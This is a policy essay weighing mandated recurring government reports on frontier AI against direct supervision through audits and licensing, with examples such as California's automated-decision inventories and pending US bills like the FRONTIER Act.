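Congress has become less willing to conduct routine oversight, an observation that LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* attributes to Elaine Kamarck. Kamarck has proposed a new congressional office to give early warning of government failures. A law that requires assessments on set dates is an easier remedy, because legislators have to agree to it only once.

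Deadlines are also meant to overcome reluctance within agencies. The Congressional Research Service says a required plan can force attention to matters an agency "might otherwise choose to deprioritize". Basumallik and colleagues make a similar argument about the Pentagon, where programmes compete fiercely for the leadership's attention. They say the AI Futures Steering Committee could be a "forcing function", something that makes people deal with a subject. They note that the department has used such committees to spur work on software and autonomous systems.

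The evidence so far only partly supports the premise that deadlines make agencies start earlier and put in more effort. Lawrence and colleagues found no public trace of compliance with most of the early federal AI requirements, but large agencies did much better when the White House pressed them under President Biden's 2023 order. Deadlines seem to work best when someone with power over the agency cares about them. Testing the premise would require comparing agencies that have a deadline with similar agencies that don't, which is hard because Congress often orders reports on subjects that are already getting attention.

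### Whittlestone and Clark's proposal

The fullest argument for repeated study is in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark was at Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. They thought governments relied too much on convening experts, which was slow and irregular. Face recognition and deepfakes had surprised officials, though the underlying technologies had been in development for well over a decade.

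One proposal is that governments both measure and monitor AI. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring means repeating the measurement to reveal changes. Officials would check products already on the market for problems such as bias and unreliability. They would also track research through test scores, publications and the inputs used: money, data and computing power. The inputs can give earlier warning than test scores. If a company starts using far more computing power, for example, officials can expect a more capable system before anyone outside the company can try it. By comparing trends, they might also notice that AI for hacking was advancing faster than AI for defence.

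Face recognition shows how such work can build on itself. Government measurements helped outsiders find a problem, which the government then studied on a much larger scale. A research project called Gender Shades used a dataset and method that built on earlier work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2018 it found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. The following year NIST tested more than a hundred systems and published 1,200 pages of technical analysis.

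Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do much of this work themselves. Contractors could help, but officials should choose the questions and keep the data and tools for reuse. Staff who did the measuring would work closely with policymakers and could advise other departments.

The two authors also recognized that their idea could fail if a government set up a measurement body that had weak links to the rest of government and produced information nobody needed for a decision. To avoid this, they proposed starting with small pilot projects, each for officials who had a clear use for the answer.

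One part of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal is now outdated. They did not want governments to seek privileged access to companies' internal information, and expected officials to test mostly what an ordinary customer could buy. In 2020 OpenAI published details of how it had built and trained GPT-3, but the Institute for Progress says companies now disclose very little of this kind. Tests of public products would also miss the models that developers use only internally.

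### Who argues for continuous measurement now

In *Import AI 446*, Clark (2026) agrees with the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that measuring a property of AI systems makes it easier to govern. Steinhardt's essay compares AI measurement to carbon dioxide monitoring and COVID-19 testing, both of which helped governments decide what to do. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks for a dedicated government function to track what frontier models can do in cybersecurity. Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, which suggests that it isn't supporting measurement just to avoid regulation, as an AI company might.

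The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, at least $84 million a year. The institute had earlier recommended a staff of 184, some of whom CAISI could place inside AI companies.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. One of its purposes is to give Congress empirical data for overseeing AI, according to the summary on Congress Docket. The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026) is closer to a recurring mandated assessment because it would require a report on China's advanced AI capabilities within 180 days of enactment and another every year for three years. Four reports on the same questions could show a trend that a single study would miss.

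But results are hard to keep comparable when the technology improves this fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has warned that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". One of its measures is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 50% success. The blogger thezvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, quotes METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

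When an agency replaces a test, it can give some models both the old and new versions so that readers can connect the results. This takes experienced staff, who Steinhardt says are scarce because measurement is "less glamorous than capabilities research". A mandate without money to hire them might build very little capacity. The premise about repetition would fail if each edition had new authors and new tests and could not be compared with the last.

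### What publication adds

OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* states the fourth premise: "Transparency creates accountability". If an official assessment reports that a danger is growing, a minister or committee chair can no longer claim not to have known, and journalists and campaigners can ask what has happened since.

When a government publishes its recurring assessments, outsiders can use them to warn others about problems. In their work on elections, Cameron and Gordon argue that voters tend to ignore a challenger's warning unless they can check it with almost no effort, because the other side will call it fake. An official finding could make warnings from a government's critics easier to check. Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* proposes that CAISI publish some of its evaluations of frontier models alongside its classified work. Reports that go only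 to committees, such as those on autonomous weapons, can't help the public check such warnings.

Some evidence already counts against the premise that publishing findings puts pressure on officials to act. By 2025, agencies had carried out only four of the 35 AI recommendations that the GAO published in 2023. Their inaction was public, and most of them seem to have tolerated that. Findings about catastrophic risk might attract more attention than findings about software inventories. But if officials could repeatedly leave serious warnings unanswered without legislators or the press objecting, publication would not have the effect supporters expect.

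### Why not rely on voluntary reports?

Governments already publish AI research that no law requires, but supporters of a mandate argue that whoever runs a voluntary series can stop it at will. Whittlestone and Clark give the example of Amazon, which held a yearly contest from 2015 to 2017 to test how well robots could pick items and put them on shelves. Each round produced useful information about the state of robotics, but Amazon then ended the contest. Whittlestone and Clark understood the reason to be that progress had been slower than the company hoped. They also noted that projects at think tanks and companies are less certain to last than "mandated government functions".

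Amazon is a company, so this example is weak evidence of how often governments drop their own studies. Biden's AI order is a closer parallel because President Trump could revoke it on his own, which he could not have done with a statute. A legal duty does not guarantee continuity, as the missing reports on Pacific migration showed, but in that case the duty gave the affected governments a reason to go to court. The supporters' reply would fail if voluntary series survived changes of government and unwelcome findings as often as mandatory ones did.

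### A mandate as a political compromise

Some critics consider a reporting duty too weak. Anthropic supported the state laws that made developers publish their safety practices, but now says "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". An assessment by a public body adds an independent judgement but doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

Supporters can answer that a report may be all that legislators can agree on. The Congressional Research Service describes reporting as a possible "compromise position" when members disagree about giving the executive a new power, with Congress granting the power but requiring reports on its use. Similarly, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)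 reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would have required outside audits of advanced AI developers.

A modest law can also prepare regulators for a stronger one. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends reporting requirements now so that governments learn to collect and analyse information about frontier AI before they need to act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a frontier developer's framework for giving far more detail on overriding state laws than on methods of measurement.

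Congress may now have stronger options than a reporting mandate. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has passed, so a reporting mandate may still be the most that Congress will enact. Even if one does pass, the new regulator would need people who already know how to test models. But a mandate would do harm if legislators who could have passed one of these bills settled for a report, or used the next report as a reason to wait.

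## The case that mandated reports become paperwork

Sceptics accept that a legal deadline can make an agency produce a report, but they doubt that it makes the agency think harder about the subject or makes legislators pay attention to the findings. They argue that even when everyone involved is diligent and honest, and responds sensibly to the demands of their own job, the report may not inform any decision.

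### How a report becomes box-ticking

A committee can easily check whether a report has arrived, but judging its quality takes time and expertise. The Congressional Research Service identified the standard parts of a reporting clause, and none of them specifies a decision that the report should inform. An official can therefore comply with the law by sending a weak report, as long as it arrives on time.

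*Unrequired Reading* (The Washington Post, 2014) describes a yearly report to Congress on imports of dog and cat fur. Michael Mullen, formerly of Customs and Border Protection, used to suggest holding the report back to see whether anyone in Congress would ask for it, but his bosses always refused. None of the seven committees that received the report told the newspaper it was useful.

The senior people a law names as a report's authors are busy, so they hand the drafting to their staff. Staff can describe existing policy, but they can't settle a dispute between two departments or commit the agency to something new. This is one reason Basumallik and colleagues worry that the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee could become a "box-checking exercise".

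The draft then goes back up for approval. Four customs offices checked the fur report before the deputy commissioner and the commissioner saw it. Some reports need approval from a cabinet secretary or even the President, according to Pray's 2005 law review article, *Congressional Reporting Requirements*. Reviewers have good reason to cut or soften a finding that a colleague disputes, and little reason to sharpen one. They may also know which answer their leaders prefer. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy held that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", so a junior official would find it awkward to report that the department should wait. The White House can take an interest too. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center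 for AI safety* (2026).

A year later, the next report has to cover the same topics. The easiest draft to get approved is last year's with new dates, because every reviewer has already accepted it. This step is inferred more from people's incentives than the other steps, which former officials have described first-hand.

Finally, the people who receive the report have no duty to read it. Former congressman Cliff Stearns told the Post that he generally didn't look at agency reports because there were so many. His staff often threw them away, hoping that somebody else would read them. Technical reports are even harder to use, because Congress closed its own technology research office in 1995. Max Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress should rebuild such an office.

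When Congress doesn't respond to a report, officials have less reason to put effort into the next one. In the 1990s David Rust, an Agriculture Department employee, wrote a polished report on how his agency served the public and "never heard a thing". The next year he didn't send one, and again heard nothing. A more cautious official would have sent a short, safe report.

### California's first inventory of automated decisions

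A clear AI example comes from AB 302, a 2023 California law that requires the state's Department of Technology to report every year on "high-risk" automated systems in state agencies. These systems assist or replace human decisions that seriously affect people's lives, such as decisions about access to housing or health care. Most of this software is older and simpler than frontier AI.

The California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies for the first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), and sent weekly reminders. Of the 198 that responded, none reported a high-risk system. Much of the report is general advice about the benefits and risks of automated systems and does not depend on what the agencies answered.

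The answer was wrong. The corrections department had been using COMPAS, software that scores prisoners, for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The employment department had used a fraud-detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020. Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, asked the state for the data behind the report and received one spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency, they write in CalMatters' *California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026). They point out that the law has no process for verifying an agency's answer and no penalty for a false one.

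### Why organisations keep up procedures for show

The sociology paper *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers an explanation for behaviour like this. It argues that organisations adopt many procedures because society expects them, whether or not the procedures help with the work. Having the right departments, plans and reviews makes an organisation look responsible, which keeps money and support coming. But the procedures often conflict with what the work needs, so organisations separate the two, which the paper calls decoupling. Managers keep up the formal structure, staff get things done informally, and inspection becomes a ceremony. For example, an econometric analysis can make a company's plans look sound to investors "though no one may read, understand, or believe" it.

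Meyer and Rowan thought that outsiders such as government agencies, accreditors and boards often accept an organisation's paperwork at face value, because this keeps the relationship more stable than inspection would. A mandated report lets the agency show that it takes AI seriously and lets the committee show that it is overseeing the agency, so neither gains much by asking whether the report was useful.

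Meyer and Rowan also expected ceremony to matter most where people can't easily judge an organisation's output, as with schools, and least where they can. A committee can check a count of suspicious drug orders fairly easily, but it will struggle to tell a good estimate of the risk of a rare AI catastrophe from a poor one.

Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with schools, hospitals and businesses but collected no data to test it. They suggested experiments, such as testing whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. They took no position on whether ceremonial organisations do worse overall, because people may work harder when others trust them to act in good faith.

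Twenty years later, the accounting scholar Michael Power made a related argument about auditing in *The Audit Society*. Since the early 1980s, auditing had spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, which Power attributed to political demands for accountability and control. Auditors often examine an organisation's internal controls instead of its work, so good records can be enough to pass. According to Bogdanor's review, *In checking, we trust*, Power concluded that the growth of auditing was unlikely to bring more transparency or democracy. California's first inventory fits this pattern, because the department could document a 97% response rate but not whether the responses were true.

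Power based his argument on a broad interpretation of the spread of auditing in Britain and North America. He did not compare similar organisations with and without audits. Maltby challenged an earlier version of his thesis in *There is no such thing as audit society*. Others questioned his account of how the effects of auditing persist and change, and Power (2024) responded with a newer model of audit trails in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*. Both theories give good reasons to expect box-ticking, but neither can show how often it happens.

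### Useless, costly or harmful

Critics often combine three complaints that need different evidence. One is that the reports are useless. Lee Hamilton, a congressman who led a 1988 House review of foreign-aid reports, said that "most of them could be dispensed with", as Pray recounts. A Congressional Research Service study from the same year found that a third of a sample of several hundred reports no longer served a useful purpose. That is a lot of waste, but it suggests that the other two-thirds were still useful. The Post acknowledged that many reports are valuable, including those on Medicare's finances. The blog emptywheel (2014) suggested that the newspaper had picked the fur report out of 4,291 because it was needless.

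The second complaint is that reports cost more than they return. Pray argues that their benefits to Congress are not consistently even roughly proportional to their costs. He cites an estimate that agencies were spending $350 million a year on about 3,000 reports by 1990, or roughly $117,000 each. The Post's estimate for 1993 was only "more than $100 million", so the total is very uncertain. Pray also repeats an official's claim that one report took an agency 12.1 million hours a year, which is hard to believe because it would be full-time work for about 6,000 people.

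For frontier AI, staff time may matter more than money. Few officials know how to test advanced models, and writing reports takes time they could spend testing. Small agencies have even less time to spare, and California's first survey went to agencies including the Acupuncture Board and the state's summer school for the arts. An agency can answer "no" on a survey in a minute, but checking whether that answer is true could take weeks.

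Industry also worries about delay. When Congress told the Pentagon to write security rules for AI contractors, it required officials to weigh the security benefits against the downsides of "slowing down" AI. That requirement applies to the security rules, but an assessment that demanded a lot of testing or data from developers could slow them down too.

The third complaint is that reports do harm, either by letting legislators appear to act or by reassuring people falsely. Hamilton called a reporting requirement "an easy out or a face-saving measure" for a member who lacks the votes for a proposal. Jim Manley, a former aide to Senate Democrats, told the Post that ordering a report gives everyone "a little bit of satisfaction" and spares the Senate a long debate. Copeland and Glaberson similarly argue in their CalMatters commentary that a disclosure law accepts agencies' use of automated systems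 and builds an expensive bureaucracy around them, which makes the systems seem normal and harder to remove.

Mandated reports can give false reassurance. California told its legislature that agencies used no high-risk systems when they did. It is much harder to show that a report took the place of stronger action. Hamilton's remark partly weakens that criticism, because a member without enough votes wasn't going to pass the proposal anyway. In May 2026 California legislators killed a bill that would have stopped state employees from basing decisions solely on automated systems, but there is no evidence that the yearly inventory was the reason.

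The claim that mandated reports are useless also partly conflicts with the claim that they are harmful. If nobody reads a report, its findings can't mislead anyone, although a legislator can still point to its existence as proof of action.

### An empty report and a better mandate

Suppose Congress orders the Secretary of Commerce to report every year on advanced AI. The law lists four items, similar to some of those Congress gave the Pentagon's steering committee, and the Secretary covers them all on time:

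- **Expected progress:** AI models are improving quickly and will probably continue to do so, though the pace is uncertain. A chart shows public test scores up to last spring.
- **Risks:** AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and people could lose control of it. Each risk deserves continued attention.
- **Government action:** Eleven agencies held 46 meetings on AI and published six guidance documents.
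- **Strategy:** Agencies should coordinate closely, work with industry, and balance safety with innovation.

A mandated report might be accurate and include everything the statute requires, but still not help a committee chair choose between two courses of action. The Secretary could send almost the same text even if the models had become twice as dangerous since the previous year.

A better mandate would start from a decision. Suppose the Secretary already has the power to make developers submit new models for government testing before release, and the open question is whether to use that power because of cyberattacks. Congress could write this instead:

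1. By 1 February each year, the government's testing centre must report whether any model it tested could break into a set of realistic practice networks without expert help, and compare the results with the previous year's.
2. If any model broke into more than a tenth of the networks, the Secretary must make testing before release compulsory within 60 days, or explain in writing to the committees why not.
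3. If no model did, the Secretary must state within 60 days whether testing will stay voluntary, and what result would change that.
4. The centre's director signs the findings. Other offices may attach objections but may not edit the text.

A list of meetings would no longer satisfy the law, and the centre couldn't reuse last year's results. Officials who disputed a finding would have to do so openly. The Secretary would have to use the report because it would trigger a deadline, even if nobody in Congress read it.

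The new version also has weaknesses. The one-tenth threshold is arbitrary, officials could choose practice networks that were too easy or too hard, and the clause covers only one danger. Congress might need several such clauses, or a short general section where the centre could raise a threat that nobody had thought to ask about.

### Can better design solve the problem?

Supporters of mandates can reply that the sceptics' examples are mostly badly designed reports, and California's second inventory gives them some support. For the *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), California Department of Technology officials met agencies to ask whether each system was switched on, whom it affected, and how staff used its output. They listed six high-risk systems in use, including COMPAS, up from none the year before. The law had not changed, and the department attributed the increase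 to its more thorough questioning.

But the department describes following up only with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. That could correct systems reported by mistake, and six agencies did withdraw their entries, but it would not catch an agency that wrongly reported having none. Each agency decided for itself whether a system counted as high-risk. Copeland and Glaberson say the state left out known systems, including one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. The law also still doesn't specify what anyone should do about a system once it is on the list.

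Sceptics answer that better designs exist but legislatures rarely choose them. If Congress orders a report to avoid an argument, naming a decision in the law would restart the argument. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress only occasionally withholds money until a report arrives. Campaigns to repeal useless reports have had modest success, so weak mandates can last for decades.

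Legislators can also have a more respectable reason to keep a mandate vague, because a standard written into a statute can quickly go out of date and is difficult to change. In the Pentagon's model-assessment law, Congress set no minimum performance standards and left terms such as "governance structures" undefined. Basumallik and colleagues would have liked more guidance, but for this reason they understand the caution about standards.

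Legislators sometimes try to tie a report to a decision, as in the Senate's proposed clause on AI export licences. They can write such a clause because they already know which decision concerns them. With frontier AI, they often order a study because they don't yet know what they should be deciding, so tying the report to a decision, though the better design, is hardest when they most need the information.

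## The case for direct supervision instead of reports

A report to Congress can describe a dangerous AI model but can't block it. Supporters of direct supervision want government staff or government-licensed inspectors to examine the most advanced models, and an official to have the power to block one. Congress would set the rules once, in advance, instead of having to pass a law each time an assessment contained a warning.

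Supporters of direct supervision argue that annual reports can come too late, since a company can train a model, use it internally and release it between one report and the next. They also argue that even a punctual and excellent report leaves the decision with the company until legislators act. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups argued that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to write those standards, and they wanted compulsory, independent audits. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compared AI with social media, where in his view Congress did nothing and left the companies to regulate themselves.

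### Reporting, auditing and licensing

Reporting, auditing and licensing differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. A company that only has to file a report remains free to release its model. In an audit, an outside examiner checks the company against a standard, but the company can usually still release the model unless an official or a court intervenes. Under licensing, the company has to wait until someone approves the model.

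The word "audit" can mean two different jobs. An auditor may check only whether a company followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass. Or the auditor may judge whether the plan is good enough to prevent a disaster. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compared this more demanding job to "an independent crash test of the products themselves".

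Policymakers who choose a tool must still decide who should do the testing. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, argues for compulsory vetting before release and treats CAISI and licensed private examiners as two strong options for carrying it out.

### The proposals in Congress

None of the following proposals was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Status | Who tests | What can stop a model |
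|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Bill, September 2025 | Department of Energy | Only the developer's failure to cooperate |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Private verifiers with a CAISI licence | An attorney general can go to court |
| FRONTIER Act, original | Bill, July 2026 | Private verifiers with a Commerce Department licence | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
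| FRONTIER Act, revised | Revised bill | Independent verifiers | Government power to block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill, December 2026 | Independent verifiers | Refusal of the approval needed for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary |

The oldest of these is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for models above the same computing threshold that California uses. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation.

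But the bill sets no pass mark. A developer that cooperated fully and did terribly in the tests could still release its model, and the ban on release doesn't cover models used only internally. The bill also doesn't specify how often the department must test. *Review* (2025), from the blog Chemical Facility Security News, called the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That prediction may be right, but the bill as written gives officials access to models without the power to veto them.

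The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a system of permanent oversight to Congress, based on the test results, and would have to update it every year. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is therefore partly a recurring assessment required by law, with compulsory testing to supply the evidence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that both senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

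Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, took a different approach in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released on 4 June 2026. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support it, according to LawAI. Private examiners called independent verification organisations would monitor the most powerful models and report to CAISI at least twice a year. CAISI would license these organisations, with funding of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with yearly revenue above $500 million would also have to publish their safety frameworks, that violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and that states would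 lose the power to regulate AI development for three years.

Seven weeks later the same two representatives introduced the part of the draft that covers frontier models as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a developer would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

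The verifier would report at least every six months, to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. If it later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so. The company would have 14 days after each regular report to explain how it would fix any problems. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a real prospect that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

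The Secretary, but not the verifier, could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order could then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The penalty for violating an order could reach $10 million a day.

This emergency power would exist from the day the bill became law, but the routine checks would start later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable verifier was licensed, existing companies in the top tier would have a year to hire one, and the verifier could then take six months to report. If everyone used all the time allowed, the first routine report would arrive about two years after enactment, plus the time it took to license that first verifier.

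Under the original FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive a yearly summary of safety incidents from January 2028, a yearly GAO report on the market for verifiers and their independence, notice of each emergency order within three days, and a report every six months on how the Secretary had used the power to issue those orders. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

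Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim and colleagues compare her new version with Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and find it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the original, the new version leaves stronger state laws in place.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in a 3 December news release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only full licensing scheme among these proposals. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, but independent organisations would do the testing.

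The SAFE AI Act would have the government do its own testing. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) published an outline on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, and a discussion draft followed. Evaluators stationed inside the companies would test models against government standards before anyone used them, even internally. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grew and to keep people in meaningful control of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals but think it would start too late. The Secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the rest would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed the act on 1 January 2027.

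Senators have also been negotiating an AI bill. A September draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### What the White House has done without Congress

The administration has moved faster than Congress, but on a weaker legal basis. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models and stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since April still amount to "a de facto licensing regime". Hashim and colleagues similarly describe the MONITOR Act as formalising what the administration already does. If so, companies face something like a licensing requirement, but no statute defines the test they have to pass or requires officials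 to report their decisions to Congress.

On 4 October President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier he had dismissed the need for urgent federal regulation. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the group. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

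At the same meeting the group commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The report is to cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with both peaceful and military uses, and the control of AI models. The executive branch ordered this assessment for itself, so the White House can decide whether Congress sees it and whether anyone updates it.

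The Super Intelligence Force also works with companies through an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed in September. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance.

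All of this is voluntary, and the December deadline is for hiring an auditor, not for finishing the audit. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31, and the public might wait a year to learn whether the auditor had found anything.

The government also has power as a customer. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more. They would have to report thefts of model weights within 72 hours and certify at least every 90 days that the information they had given the department was still accurate. The bill would require disclosure by developers rather than supervision, but a company with a large contract to lose has a reason to take that requirement seriously.

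### Does supervision replace assessment?

The proposals for direct supervision suggest that it doesn't remove the need for reports. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires a yearly update to Congress, and the original FRONTIER Act requires three series of regular reports. Even the Super Intelligence Force began by commissioning a study.

A supervisor first has to know which models to examine. Several of these proposals, like California's law, rely on the amount of computing used in training, but developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds every two years and could only raise them. If a dangerous model fell below a threshold, Congress would have to lower the threshold, and would need evidence to do so. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but it would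 take effect only if Congress approved it by resolution. Legislators would struggle to judge either change without something like the yearly review of definitions that California has ordered.

The supervisor also has to decide what counts as too dangerous. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model could speed up drug discovery but also has a small chance of helping someone make a biological weapon. Two verifiers might agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the precautions were adequate, because they estimate the odds of an attack differently. Giving an official the power to stop the model ensures that someone has to estimate those odds, but it doesn't make the estimate easier.

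Direct supervision also requires someone to check the supervisor. Under the original bill, the executive branch, including the President, can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's emergency power. If the Secretary ignored a warning, no other agency could step in on that ground. Yet the topics listed for the six-monthly report to Congress are the orders the Secretary issued, renewed, withdrew or let lapse, along with hearings, court cases and changes in method. The list does not include warnings from verifiers that the Secretary decided not to act on. Congress could therefore miss the failures to intervene, which are probably the cases it should worry about most.

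A legal duty to answer findings by a deadline would easily close that gap. The law could require the Secretary to tell the committees about each referral and explain any decision to decline one. This would add another report, but it would address a particular decision.

### Cost, capacity, capture and innovation

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, because the original FRONTIER Act puts most of the cost of verification on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and they can afford it. The cost to government is more of a problem in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Chemical Facility Security News points out that the bill provides no new funding for an ambitious testing programme.

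Finding enough capable people is harder. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates an Under Secretary and allows 180 days for three major sets of rules, but authorises no budget beyond the fees for running a register of companies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, replies that private specialists would provide the expertise, leaving the Commerce Department to set licensing criteria and intervene only in an emergency.

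This answers only part of the objection. Officials would do less testing, but they would still have to judge whether a verifier's methods were sound and whether to believe its warnings. Some agencies struggled to list their own AI software, which gives little confidence that they could do this well. An overwhelmed regulator could hold up safe models for months under the MONITOR Act, or let dangerous ones through under the original FRONTIER Act.

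Critics also worry about capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Under the original FRONTIER Act, each company hires its own verifier, so a strict verifier might lose a very large client. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, replies that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate. The bill also requires rules on conflicts of interest.

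Competition might not help, though, because companies choose their verifiers, and verifiers could compete by being lenient. Revoking a licence after a catastrophe would come too late for the victims. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct, which removes one reason to be careful. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act would not depend on a company's fees, but people who work inside a company for months may come to share its views or hope for a job there.

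The objection with the most political weight is that supervision would slow American companies down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation", Solender reported. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, argued that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That is a good answer for start-ups, but it doesn't address the concern about the leading companies, which are the ones competing with China.

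The burden on those companies depends on the proposal. The original FRONTIER Act would let them release a model without asking first, while the MONITOR Act would make them wait. The SAFE AI Act would let the government deliberately slow progress, which the act's supporters consider a benefit. Developers have not always seen licensing as a serious threat. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

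### Where the two sides agree

Supporters of reports and supporters of supervision both want government experts to keep measuring what frontier models can do, with better access to the companies than outsiders get now. The Office of Rep. Whitesides says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors. That bill proposes monitoring, but CAISI would need the same data to enforce the SAFE AI Act's limits on growing capabilities. One supporter of the original FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, praised its audits because they would keep Congress, the courts and the public informed, which is also the usual argument for reports.

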